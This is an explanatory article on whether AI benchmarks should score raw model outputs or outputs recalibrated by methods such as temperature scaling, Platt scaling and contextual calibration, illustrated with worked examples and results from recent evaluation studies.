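# Raw or Recalibrated: Which Outputs Should AI Evaluations Score?

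## What an evaluation scores, from model output to benchmark number

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which the evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, collects the responses and turns them into a number. When many evaluators use the same tasks and marking, the test becomes a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose between products, and governments use related tests to judge whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Most systems tested today are large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text.

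An evaluator transform is any operation the evaluator performs on outputs, or on a grader's verdicts, before computing the score. It can be clerical, such as finding the letter C in a paragraph of explanation, or statistical, such as lowering every probability a model gives because the model was overconfident on earlier questions. Raw output is what the system returns under its stated settings, before any transform. Two evaluators can start from identical responses and publish very different scores because they chose different transforms. This raises the question of whether a benchmark should score the raw output or the transformed output.

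### One question, from prompt to reply

An evaluation might include the multiple-choice question "Which of these planets has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Venus?" The answer key gives C. The evaluator sends the model a prompt containing the question and an instruction to pick a letter and state a confidence.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

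p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the logits at the start of the reply are 8 for the word "The", 5 for "C", 4 for "B", 2 for "A" and 1 for "D", with every other token too low to matter. Softmax then gives "The" a probability of 93%, "C" 4.6%, "B" 1.7%, and "A" and "D" about 0.3% combined.

The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can use sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Either way, this reply will probably begin with "The", and the full reply might be "The shortest day is Jupiter's, at about ten hours, so C. I am 95% sure."

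The evaluator now has the token probabilities, the text, and the confidence the model stated in the text. Any of these could be called the "raw output". In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) divide confidence signals in a similar way, adding behaviour such as hedging or refusing. They warn that the signals are not interchangeable. A model's token probabilities can match its success rate while its stated confidences do not, or the reverse.

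Even the token probability of one fixed answer depends on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different lead-in text, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed. On a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, token probability scored 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. An evaluator who used the bare question would therefore conclude that stated confidence is the better guide to the models' mistakes, while one who used the original prompt would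 conclude that token probability is.

### Two ways to score a choice

In option-probability scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted options and takes the highest as its answer. With single letters this means reading four logits and applying softmax to those four alone, as *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) does. In the planet example, C's share rises from 4.6% to 70% and B's from 1.7% to 26%, because "The" has dropped out of the sum. When the options are whole phrases, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) also divides by the number of tokens ℓ, so that a long option does not lose merely for being long:

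score(y | x) = (1/ℓ) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yⱼ is the j-th token of the option.

In generated-answer scoring, the evaluator uses a rule to extract the answer from the model's text, and the rule will fail on some replies. Option-probability scoring always returns an answer, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. *MORABLES* (2025) could get log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but none from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5. To work around this limit, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used option likelihoods for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones, so comparing the two groups also means comparing two scoring methods.

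Option-probability scoring has a weakness: it returns an answer even when the model gives the options almost no probability. The letters behind the 70% for C held under 7% of the probability between them, which the renormalised figure doesn't show. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension item, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers, given only a short note on the passage, would get the item right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the small open model Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on "A", because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together held about five trillionths, but softmax over them still produces a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, such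 forecasts ranked the reader's right and wrong answers no better than chance (0.493, where 0.5 is chance). Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the figure to 0.615.

A score can still be useful when the model puts little probability on the options. Guo and colleagues also tested a method that asks a model whether its own answer is true and compares its probabilities for "True" and "False". Those two words held almost none of the probability, yet the comparison separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.660 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.860 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

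How often the two methods disagree depends on the setup. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the text answers of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that text answers were more stable when the question changed in superficial ways. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found close agreement on 1,000 MMLU questions using one set of weights. Generated answers scored 77.2% with no examples in the prompt and 75.2% with five, while option likelihoods scored 75.8%. A fourth run scored 21.1%, slightly below random guessing. Its scorer looked for the answer letter at the first position of a chat-formatted reply, where the letter did not reliably appear. In that experiment, at least, the low score came from reading the wrong position, and probabilities read in the right position did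 about as well as text. First-position scoring produced far smaller gaps on two other model families, 12.6 and 1.6 points, so a check on one family does not show how large the gap will be on another.

### The stages of an evaluation

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole process as one nested function:

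S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

It reads from the inside out. D is the data, here the planet question and its key. P is the prompt specification, which wraps the question in instructions. I is inference, where the software runs the model m under settings such as the sampling method and maximum reply length. E is extraction and scoring, where the evaluator extracts "C" from the reply and compares it with the key. A is aggregation, which combines the marks for all questions into the score S. Evaluator transforms come after I.

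Re-scoring is a clean way to test a transform because the evaluator keeps the stored outputs and changes only a later stage, so any difference in the score is due to that change. In re-generation, the evaluator changes the prompt or the inference settings and runs the model again to produce new outputs. Verma did both with the model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. One frozen set of replies scored 90.37%, 87.87% or 54.59%, depending on which of three rules extracted the final number. In a separate experiment, raising the maximum reply length from 8 tokens to 1,024 gave the model room to work out its answers, and accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%.

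*Scoring Workflow*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect, describes a command that applies a new scorer to a saved log without calling the model again. By default, the command adds the new scores beside the old ones. An evaluator who keeps the logs can therefore publish both a raw and a transformed score with little more compute than one score requires.

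*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators keep full logs of inputs, outputs and judges' verdicts. It also recommends using the same marking criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Identical marking can still be unfair. For example, a rule that accepts only a bare letter as an answer lowers scores most for models that tend to explain their answers.

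### The measures, and one reply scored three ways

For each response i, let yᵢ be 1 if the evaluator marks it right and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the model's confidence that it is right. Five measures recur in this field:

- Accuracy is the share of responses that the evaluator marks right: (1/N) Σ yᵢ.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome: (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².
- Log loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to what turned out to be the case: −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].
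- Calibration error groups responses by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups counting for more.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer carries more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

For the Brier score, log loss and calibration error, lower is better. The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and a low value is easy to get. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same number. That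 model lacks discrimination, the ability of its scores to separate true cases from false ones. AUROC measures discrimination and ignores the scale of the scores.

Two rules can give different marks to the invented reply from earlier, "The shortest day is Jupiter's, at about ten hours, so C. I am 95% sure." A strict rule accepts only a single letter, so it marks this reply wrong. A lenient rule takes the last standalone letter from A to D, which is C, and marks the reply right.

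Suppose also that this model gives 95% confidence on every question. The evaluator has held-out labels for 100 other questions, which are answers set aside to check and correct the model's confidence. On those questions, 70 of the model's answers are correct under the lenient rule, so it is overconfident. The evaluator corrects this with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, T. For a single confidence, the logit is the log-odds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by a T of 3.5 gives 0.84, which converts back to a probability of 70%.

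| Treatment of the reply | Mark | Confidence | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, stated confidence | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| Lenient rule, stated confidence | Right | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Lenient rule, rescaled confidence | Right | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.36 |

On this one reply, rescaling makes the score worse, because the model was right and rescaling lowered its nearly certain confidence. But if the model gets 70 out of 100 new questions right, rescaling lowers the average Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.21, log loss from 0.93 to 0.61, and calibration error from 0.25 to zero. Accuracy stays at 70%, and AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer still has the same confidence, so the user is no better able to tell which 30 are wrong. If all the replies have the same chatty form, accuracy under the strict rule is 0%.

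### What users receive, or what a simple fix would leave

An evaluator has to decide which of these numbers to use for comparing models and which to use in a claim about safety. One position is to score what users receive. A person reading the planet reply sees "95% sure", and nobody changes it to 70% first. The main premise comes from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who argue that users, and the automated agents that act on a model's output, see only the generated text and have to rely on the confidence it conveys. If a developer ships an overconfident model, the overconfidence is part of the product, and a score that removes it describes a system that nobody is using. The defect is also hard to learn about elsewhere. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation of nine recent model releases and found no calibration results.

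The other position is to score the system after fixing any defects that are trivial to fix, because otherwise a model can rank lower for a fault its owner could fix in minutes. T is a single number that anyone can fit with a few hundred labelled answers. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) found that the ranking of image classification methods by log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) could change with the temperature. They concluded that evaluators should compare methods only at the best temperature for each.

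*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the mathematical form of this argument. The expected loss under a proper scoring rule splits into a calibration error, which the best possible post-processing would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. In the invented example, the Brier score of 0.2725 splits into a calibration error of 0.0625, the square of the gap between 0.95 and 0.70, and a refinement error of 0.21. On this view, the 0.0625 reflects only how the model's confidence levels are labelled, and the 0.21 reflects how well the model can tell cases apart. The recalibrated score is meant to measure competence (what a system is able to do), while the raw score measures performance (what it did).

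Whether to score raw or recalibrated outputs depends largely on how easy recalibration is. It requires labelled answers, access to a confidence number and someone to apply it after deployment. It can fail even when these requirements are met. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports answer probabilities concentrated almost entirely on one token, with gaps between logits so large that the remaining differences were mostly noise. According to the paper's analysis, this left no useful signal for temperature scaling to adjust.

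## Recalibrating probabilities with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one positive number T before softmax, is the simplest common form of recalibration. It gives option k the probability

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and spreads the probability more evenly, and a T below 1 does the opposite. In the planet question, the logits for C, B, A and D were 5, 4, 2 and 1, and softmax over those four alone gave C 70% and B 26%. With T = 2, the logits become 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5, so C falls to 51% and B rises to 31%. With T = 0.5, C rises to 88%. As T grows without limit, every option approaches 25%.

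Developers use the same formula when they set a "temperature" for sampling text. The sampling temperature changes which tokens the model produces, whereas temperature scaling changes only the probability attached to the reply.

### Fitting the temperature

To find T, the evaluator runs the model on n held-out questions, keeps the logits, and picks the T with the lowest log loss:

L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ; T)

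Here yᵢ is the correct option for question i, and qᵢ(yᵢ; T) is the probability of that option after scaling. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a search for the best T cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one, and the search takes a fraction of a second. The evaluator then fixes T and applies it to the test questions.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best T, the average logit of the correct answers equals the average logit expected under the rescaled probabilities. In an overconfident model, the correct answers have lower logits on average than the probabilities imply, so the fit raises T until the two averages match. Because the fit matches only this overall average, a single T cannot correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

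T is better chosen by minimising log loss than by minimising calibration error. Ashukha and colleagues point out that a model that spreads its probability evenly over all options can have the lowest possible calibration error, so minimising calibration error may push T towards infinity. Log loss is a proper scoring rule and penalises the information lost in such an even spread.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced the method to the calibration literature in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the image classifiers of the time were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a 5-layer network. Late in training, a similar network's error rate fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as measured by test log loss. Fitting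 a single temperature cut the 110-layer network's calibration error to 1.3%.

Those networks are now outdated, and language models became miscalibrated for a different reason. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after instruction tuning, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* notes. Temperature scaling, the 2017 remedy for the older networks, is still used, but it works less reliably on the newer models.

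Fitting T normally requires access to the model's probabilities, which many developers hide. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) showed how to fit T without them for yes/no questions. Some commercial interfaces let a user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. If the evaluator adds −ln(t/(1−t)) to the logit for "yes", the model answers "yes" exactly when its original probability of "yes" was at least t. The evaluator asks each question once, with a random threshold t, and learns only whether the hidden probability is at least t. By averaging these one-bit answers over many questions, the evaluator can estimate the Brier score and fit T.

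The drawback is extra variance, which for the Brier score is at most one third per question. With 1,000 questions, this adds at most 0.018 to the standard error, which is small enough to detect gross overconfidence but too large to distinguish two similar models.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. Platt scaling, an older method for yes/no forecasts, has two. Write logit(p) for the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)) and σ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. Then

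q = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

In Platt scaling, the evaluator fits a and b by minimising log loss on held-out labels. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Including b helps when a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low. Suppose a model gives 20% to a class of statements that are true half the time. Temperature scaling can move the 20% towards 50%, but no finite T gets it to 50%, and no T moves a forecast past 50%. Platt scaling can do both, because a positive b raises all the log-odds.

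Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula for its shape. The evaluator sorts the held-out forecasts from lowest to highest and calculates the success rate at each level. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower success rate than the one below it, the evaluator merges the two levels and averages their rates. Five equal groups with success rates of 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90% would become 20%, 45%, 45%, 70% and 90%. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data, and merging gives the same probability to forecasts that used to differ.

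More flexible recalibration methods often do worse. On the 110-layer network from 2017, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which mixes all 100 logits using about 10,000 fitted parameters, raised the error to 25.5% because the 5,000 held-out images were too few to fit them.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger comparison of nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs. They too found that smooth maps beat methods that sort forecasts into bins. Their data came from image and tabular classification, so the result supports a smooth map as the default for language models but doesn't settle the matter.

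### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. The top answer therefore stays the same, and so does accuracy. Platt scaling can change the answer, because its shift b can move a forecast from 40% to 60%, which turns a "no" into a "yes" at a 50% threshold.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so applying a strictly increasing function to yes/no forecasts does not change it. Temperature scaling is such a function, as is Platt scaling if a is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because its flat steps create ties.

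With more than two options, temperature scaling is no longer guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged. Suppose a model answers two four-option questions. On the first, the top option's logit is 2 above that of the only other plausible option, and softmax gives it 88%. On the second, the top option's logit is 3.2 above each of the other three, which are equal, and softmax gives it 89%. At T = 2, these probabilities become 73% and 62%, so the second question now has the lower confidence, though neither top answer has changed. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly change how multiple-choice questions rank by confidence.

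### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition of the Brier score shows how much recalibration can gain. Group the forecasts by value. Group k holds a share wₖ of them, every forecast in it equals fₖ, and the event occurs in a fraction oₖ of its cases. Within the group, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is

oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The first term on the right is the group's miscalibration. The second is the scatter that remains even if the forecast equals the true frequency. Now let ō be the base rate, the frequency of the event over all cases. Averaged over the groups, the scatter equals ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)², so the whole score is

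Brier = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Statisticians call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is better when it is lower. Resolution measures how much actual outcomes differ between the groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the test questions. The refinement error from the previous section is uncertainty minus resolution.

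Ideal recalibration replaces each fₖ with oₖ, which reduces reliability to zero. The other two terms do not contain fₖ, so they don't change as long as the map keeps the groups separate. If it merges two groups with different frequencies, resolution drops and the score gets worse. Berta and colleagues state that, for any proper scoring rule, a map applied after training can never reduce refinement error, but can increase it by sending different forecasts to the same number.

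Suppose two models forecast yes/no events with a base rate of 50%. Model A gives 0.99 to half the cases and 0.01 to the other half. The event occurs in 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, so A is badly overconfident. Model B splits the cases differently, giving 0.75 to one half and 0.25 to the other, and the event occurs at exactly those rates.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
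|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 0.0361 | 0.0900 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| B, raw or recalibrated | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

B scores better than A on raw outputs, but recalibration reverses the order. A temperature of logit(0.99)/logit(0.80) = 4.60/1.39, or about 3.3, lowers A's 0.99 to 0.80. Log loss ranks them the same way before and after recalibration, with a wider raw gap: 0.93 for raw A, 0.56 for B and 0.50 for recalibrated A.

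A is better than B at telling the two kinds of case apart. A's forecasts are on the right side of 50% in 80% of cases and B's in 75%, and no relabelling of B's forecasts can close that gap. But someone who acts on every raw 99% forecast from A will be wrong one time in five. The raw result also depends on how overconfident A is. If A had given 0.96 and 0.04 instead, its raw score would have been 0.186, and it would have beaten B without recalibration.

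In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the 80% figure. With 100 held-out labels, the estimation error adds about 0.0016 to A's expected Brier score, far less than the 0.036 that recalibration removes. Because the map has only one number to estimate, a small sample is enough when the test cases resemble the held-out ones.

### Comparing models at their best temperature

Ashukha and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that evaluators should compare models only at their best temperatures, because a network's raw temperature is an accident of its training. They call the log-likelihood at this temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. It scores each model and its recalibration as one system, under the same conditions for every model.

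The rule requires labeled data for fitting T. Ashukha and colleagues proposed getting it from the test set through test-time cross-validation. The evaluator splits the test set at random into two halves, fits T on each half and scores the other half with it. Repeating this with five random splits and averaging the results reduces the noise. Fitting T on the same test items that provide the score would bias the score in the model's favor. Setting aside part of the training data would leave each network with less to learn from and make its results no longer comparable with published ones.

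The clearest example comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Test-time augmentation also averages over altered copies of each photograph. Adding augmentation to the ensemble lowered the log-likelihood at the raw temperature but raised it at the best temperature. An evaluator who looked only at raw scores would have discarded an improvement. Temperature scaling also removed most of the apparent advantage that several Bayesian networks, which are designed to express uncertainty, had over ordinary ones.

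In a similar recent case, Horowitz and Gal (2026) present NeSCal, a training method that pushes a network to give similar predictions for similar examples, in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. NeSCal compares least well with other training methods on raw calibration error, but after temperature scaling it had the lowest log loss in seven of eight image and tabular settings. Their analysis suggests that the two corrections complement each other because averaging over neighbouring examples can cancel only errors that differ between them, while temperature scaling removes an error they share, such as general overconfidence.

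A drawback of scoring this way is that once every model has its best temperature, the score adds little information beyond accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found that raw log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.86 with accuracy, and that the calibrated version had one above 0.95. Calibration also removes the part of the score that would show a buyer whether a product's probabilities are usable as they stand.

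### Recalibrating frontier models on biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large the effect can be for current language models. It introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark of biological hypotheses with known experimental outcomes. The hypotheses cover how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

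In one item, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a stomach-cancer cell line. The model reads six experimental results, including one in which the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells, one in which the drug raised it in skin cells, and three unrelated controls. It then outputs a probability that the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. In this item, the experiment did support it. The test set has 2,000 such items in each of the three areas, half with supported hypotheses and half with unsupported ones. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

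Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, along with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3 on 96,000 items and named them Ibis0. Two of these output a probability as text, and their training rewarded a low Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text.

For the recalibrated scores, the researchers applied Platt scaling to every model, separately in each area. They fitted a and b on half of the test items and scored the other half, then swapped the halves.

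| Model | Raw Brier score | After Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

Like model A, both frontier models could tell good hypotheses from bad ones, as their AUROC shows, but their raw scores were worse than the constant forecast's. Platt scaling reduced Claude Opus 5's reliability term from 0.079 to 0.002, while its resolution went from 0.050 to 0.051. On raw scores, Claude Opus 5 trailed the Ibis0 classifier by 0.100, and about 70% of that gap disappeared once both were recalibrated in the same way. Both frontier models also slightly outperformed the reasoning version of Ibis0,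 though GPT-5.6-sol's margin was tiny and the confidence intervals overlap for both.

The AUROC column allows a fair comparison because every model in EDB-Bio sorts the same hypotheses. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing models by how well their confidence separates their own right answers from their own wrong ones, because each model makes different mistakes and so the sorting problem differs from model to model.

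The frontier models' forecasts were too low on average, and the benchmark may be part of the reason. Only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene measurements in the source data are positive, but the researchers raised the share to 50% when they built the test. A model whose forecasts reflected the original rates would therefore be badly calibrated on EDB-Bio. Claude Opus 5's scores by area fit this explanation. Platt scaling cut its Brier score by 0.114 in each of the two areas where positives are rare in the source data, but by only 0.005 for genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists largely of positive findings. The pattern is weaker for GPT-5.6-sol and unclear for Qwen3. Igoe and colleagues also tried telling the models to start from a 50% prior, which improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse.

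Despite these gains, Igoe and colleagues say that recalibration is no substitute for training, because it requires correct answers from the same field. A laboratory with a new kind of experiment has no past results to fit a and b to. Training needs far more labels, but the trained model then stays calibrated without new labels from each field. Training also improves AUROC, which rescaling cannot do. The classifier's AUROC is 0.820, compared with 0.661 for the Qwen3 model without reasoning.

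Still, the raw scores make training look more effective than it was. Training Ibis0 from Qwen3 lowered the Brier score by 0.140, compared with Qwen3 without reasoning. Platt scaling alone, which fits two numbers per area, would have achieved 0.102 of that reduction. Most of the remaining 0.038 comes from better discrimination.

### Where recalibration fails

When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, temperature scaling may have no useful signal left to adjust. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found this pattern in most of the instruction-tuned model families it tested, but not in Mistral's. Models trained to reason differed by developer. The token probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed onto one option, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out, which leaves temperature scaling more signal to adjust.

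Extreme probabilities do not always mean that information is lost. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied models that return probabilities over a fixed list of options without writing any text, and whose top probability often exceeds 95%. In his example, an input has two clues that point to the same answer. Removing one clue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop in evidence, but the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%. An evaluator with the exact logits can recover such differences.

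If an interface rounds both 99.9% and 99.99% to 100%, temperature scaling can't separate them, even though their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2. The log-odds of 100% are also infinite, so the evaluator has to choose a maximum probability by hand. In their log-odds calculations, Igoe and colleagues set it at 99.9% and Delaunay at 99.99%.

A related problem is that models tend to reuse a few round numbers when they state their confidence. In EDB-Bio, every model that wrote its probability as text used fewer than 100 distinct values over 13,056 forecasts, while the classifier's output was 18 to 50 times finer. A recalibration map can move every 95% to 70%, but it cannot separate the answers that deserved 90% from those that deserved 50%. Igoe and colleagues suggest this may help explain why the resolution of Qwen3 without reasoning stayed at 0.021 after Platt scaling, compared with 0.080 for the classifier,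 but they did not isolate the cause.

A recalibration map can also pull every forecast towards the base rate. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked models to rate texts on scales such as politeness and to state their confidence that each rating was close to the human one. Platt scaling cut the average calibration error of GPT-5-mini from 0.533 to 0.031, but the recalibrated confidences tended to cluster near the model's average success rate. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and recommend temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking.

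Their own results do not support the recommendation. GPT-5-mini's Brier score was 0.157 after Platt scaling and 0.249 after temperature scaling, which also left a calibration error of 0.256. This is probably because temperature scaling cannot move a forecast across 50%. An average gap of 0.533 between confidence and success is possible only if the two often lie on opposite sides of 50%. The best temperature scaling can then do is push every forecast towards 50%, which also collapses the forecasts but gives a worse Brier score, 0.25.

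Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking of the forecasts. When it bunches them together, this is usually because the original confidences carried little information, so the narrow range is accurate. Recalibration loses ranking information only when it gives different forecasts the same value, as isotonic regression does, or when someone rounds the result.

The bunching still matters to anyone who filters by confidence, as another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They had GPT-5-nano rate how strongly sentences from the minutes of the US central bank favoured tighter monetary policy, then estimated how the ratings moved with inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's ratings. Keeping only ratings with a stated confidence above 90 lowered it further, to 0.0261. Recalibration would not have fixed this filter. If the researchers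 recalibrated with a strictly increasing map and kept the same number of top-ranked sentences, they would keep the same sentences and get the same slope. If they instead kept the cut-off at 90 after the map had pulled every forecast near a much lower base rate, they might have no sentences left.

Recalibration fails most seriously when the kind of question changes. Guo and colleagues, in 2017, assumed that held-out and test data came from the same distribution, and every method here makes the same assumption. Suppose an evaluator fits T = 3.3 to model A, so that its 99% forecasts become 80%, and then uses that T in a new field. If A is right only 60% of the time there, the recalibrated Brier score is 0.28, which is better than the raw 0.39 but worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the new field is easy and A is right 99% of the time, recalibration worsens the score from 0.01 to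 0.046.

A change in the base rate alone can do similar damage. Suppose Platt scaling correctly assigns 80% to a group of hypotheses on a benchmark where half of all hypotheses are true. In a laboratory where only 9% are true and everything else is unchanged, hypotheses given that 80% forecast would be true about 28% of the time. Igoe and colleagues name distribution shift as a risk to their Platt maps but did not test it.

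They did test whether calibration gained through training carries over to a new area. A classifier trained on two areas and tested on the third kept between 58% and 86% of the full classifier's improvement in reliability, but almost none of its improvement in resolution. They caution that the calibration may have transferred only because all three areas share the artificial 50% base rate.

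## Correcting a model's preference for certain answers

Platt scaling can turn a "no" into a "yes" because it adds one of its two numbers, b, to all of a model's log-odds. Evaluators use the same kind of shift to correct an answer preference, a tendency to choose a label or position, such as "yes" or "A", regardless of the question. Because the shift changes answers as well as probabilities, it can change accuracy, in one case by 29 points.

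### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to describe radar operators and listeners, separates two causes of wrong yes/no answers, the observer's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence the observer gets from true cases and the evidence from false ones. The threshold is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying "yes".

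Suppose a model's evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. With the threshold at 0, the model says "yes" to 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones, so it gets 84% right on a test with equal numbers of each. With the threshold at −1.5, it says "yes" to 99% of the true statements but also to 69% of the false ones. Accuracy drops to 65%, although the evidence is the same. An evaluator can recover the sensitivity, d′, from the two rates:

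d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of true statements that get a "yes", F is the share of false statements that do, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Both thresholds give a d′ of 2. A model with a d′ of 1 and a threshold midway between its two curves has a raw accuracy of 69%. This is higher than the yes-prone model's raw accuracy, even though the yes-prone model is twice as sensitive.

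For a language model, x is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and the usual threshold is 0, a probability of 50%. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, describe a case where this threshold is badly placed. GPT-3, a model from 2020, classified film reviews after reading a few labelled examples, and it gave many negative reviews more than 50% for "Positive". With the threshold at 68%, it would have been right on 94% of a validation set. Finding the best threshold takes labelled reviews, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the model's preference for "Positive" without them.

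### Contextual calibration: asking an empty question

Contextual calibration measures which answer a model prefers when it has nothing to judge. When the task is to label reviews "Positive" or "Negative", the evaluator keeps the prompt and its examples, replaces the review with "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each label. A model with no preference would give each label 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

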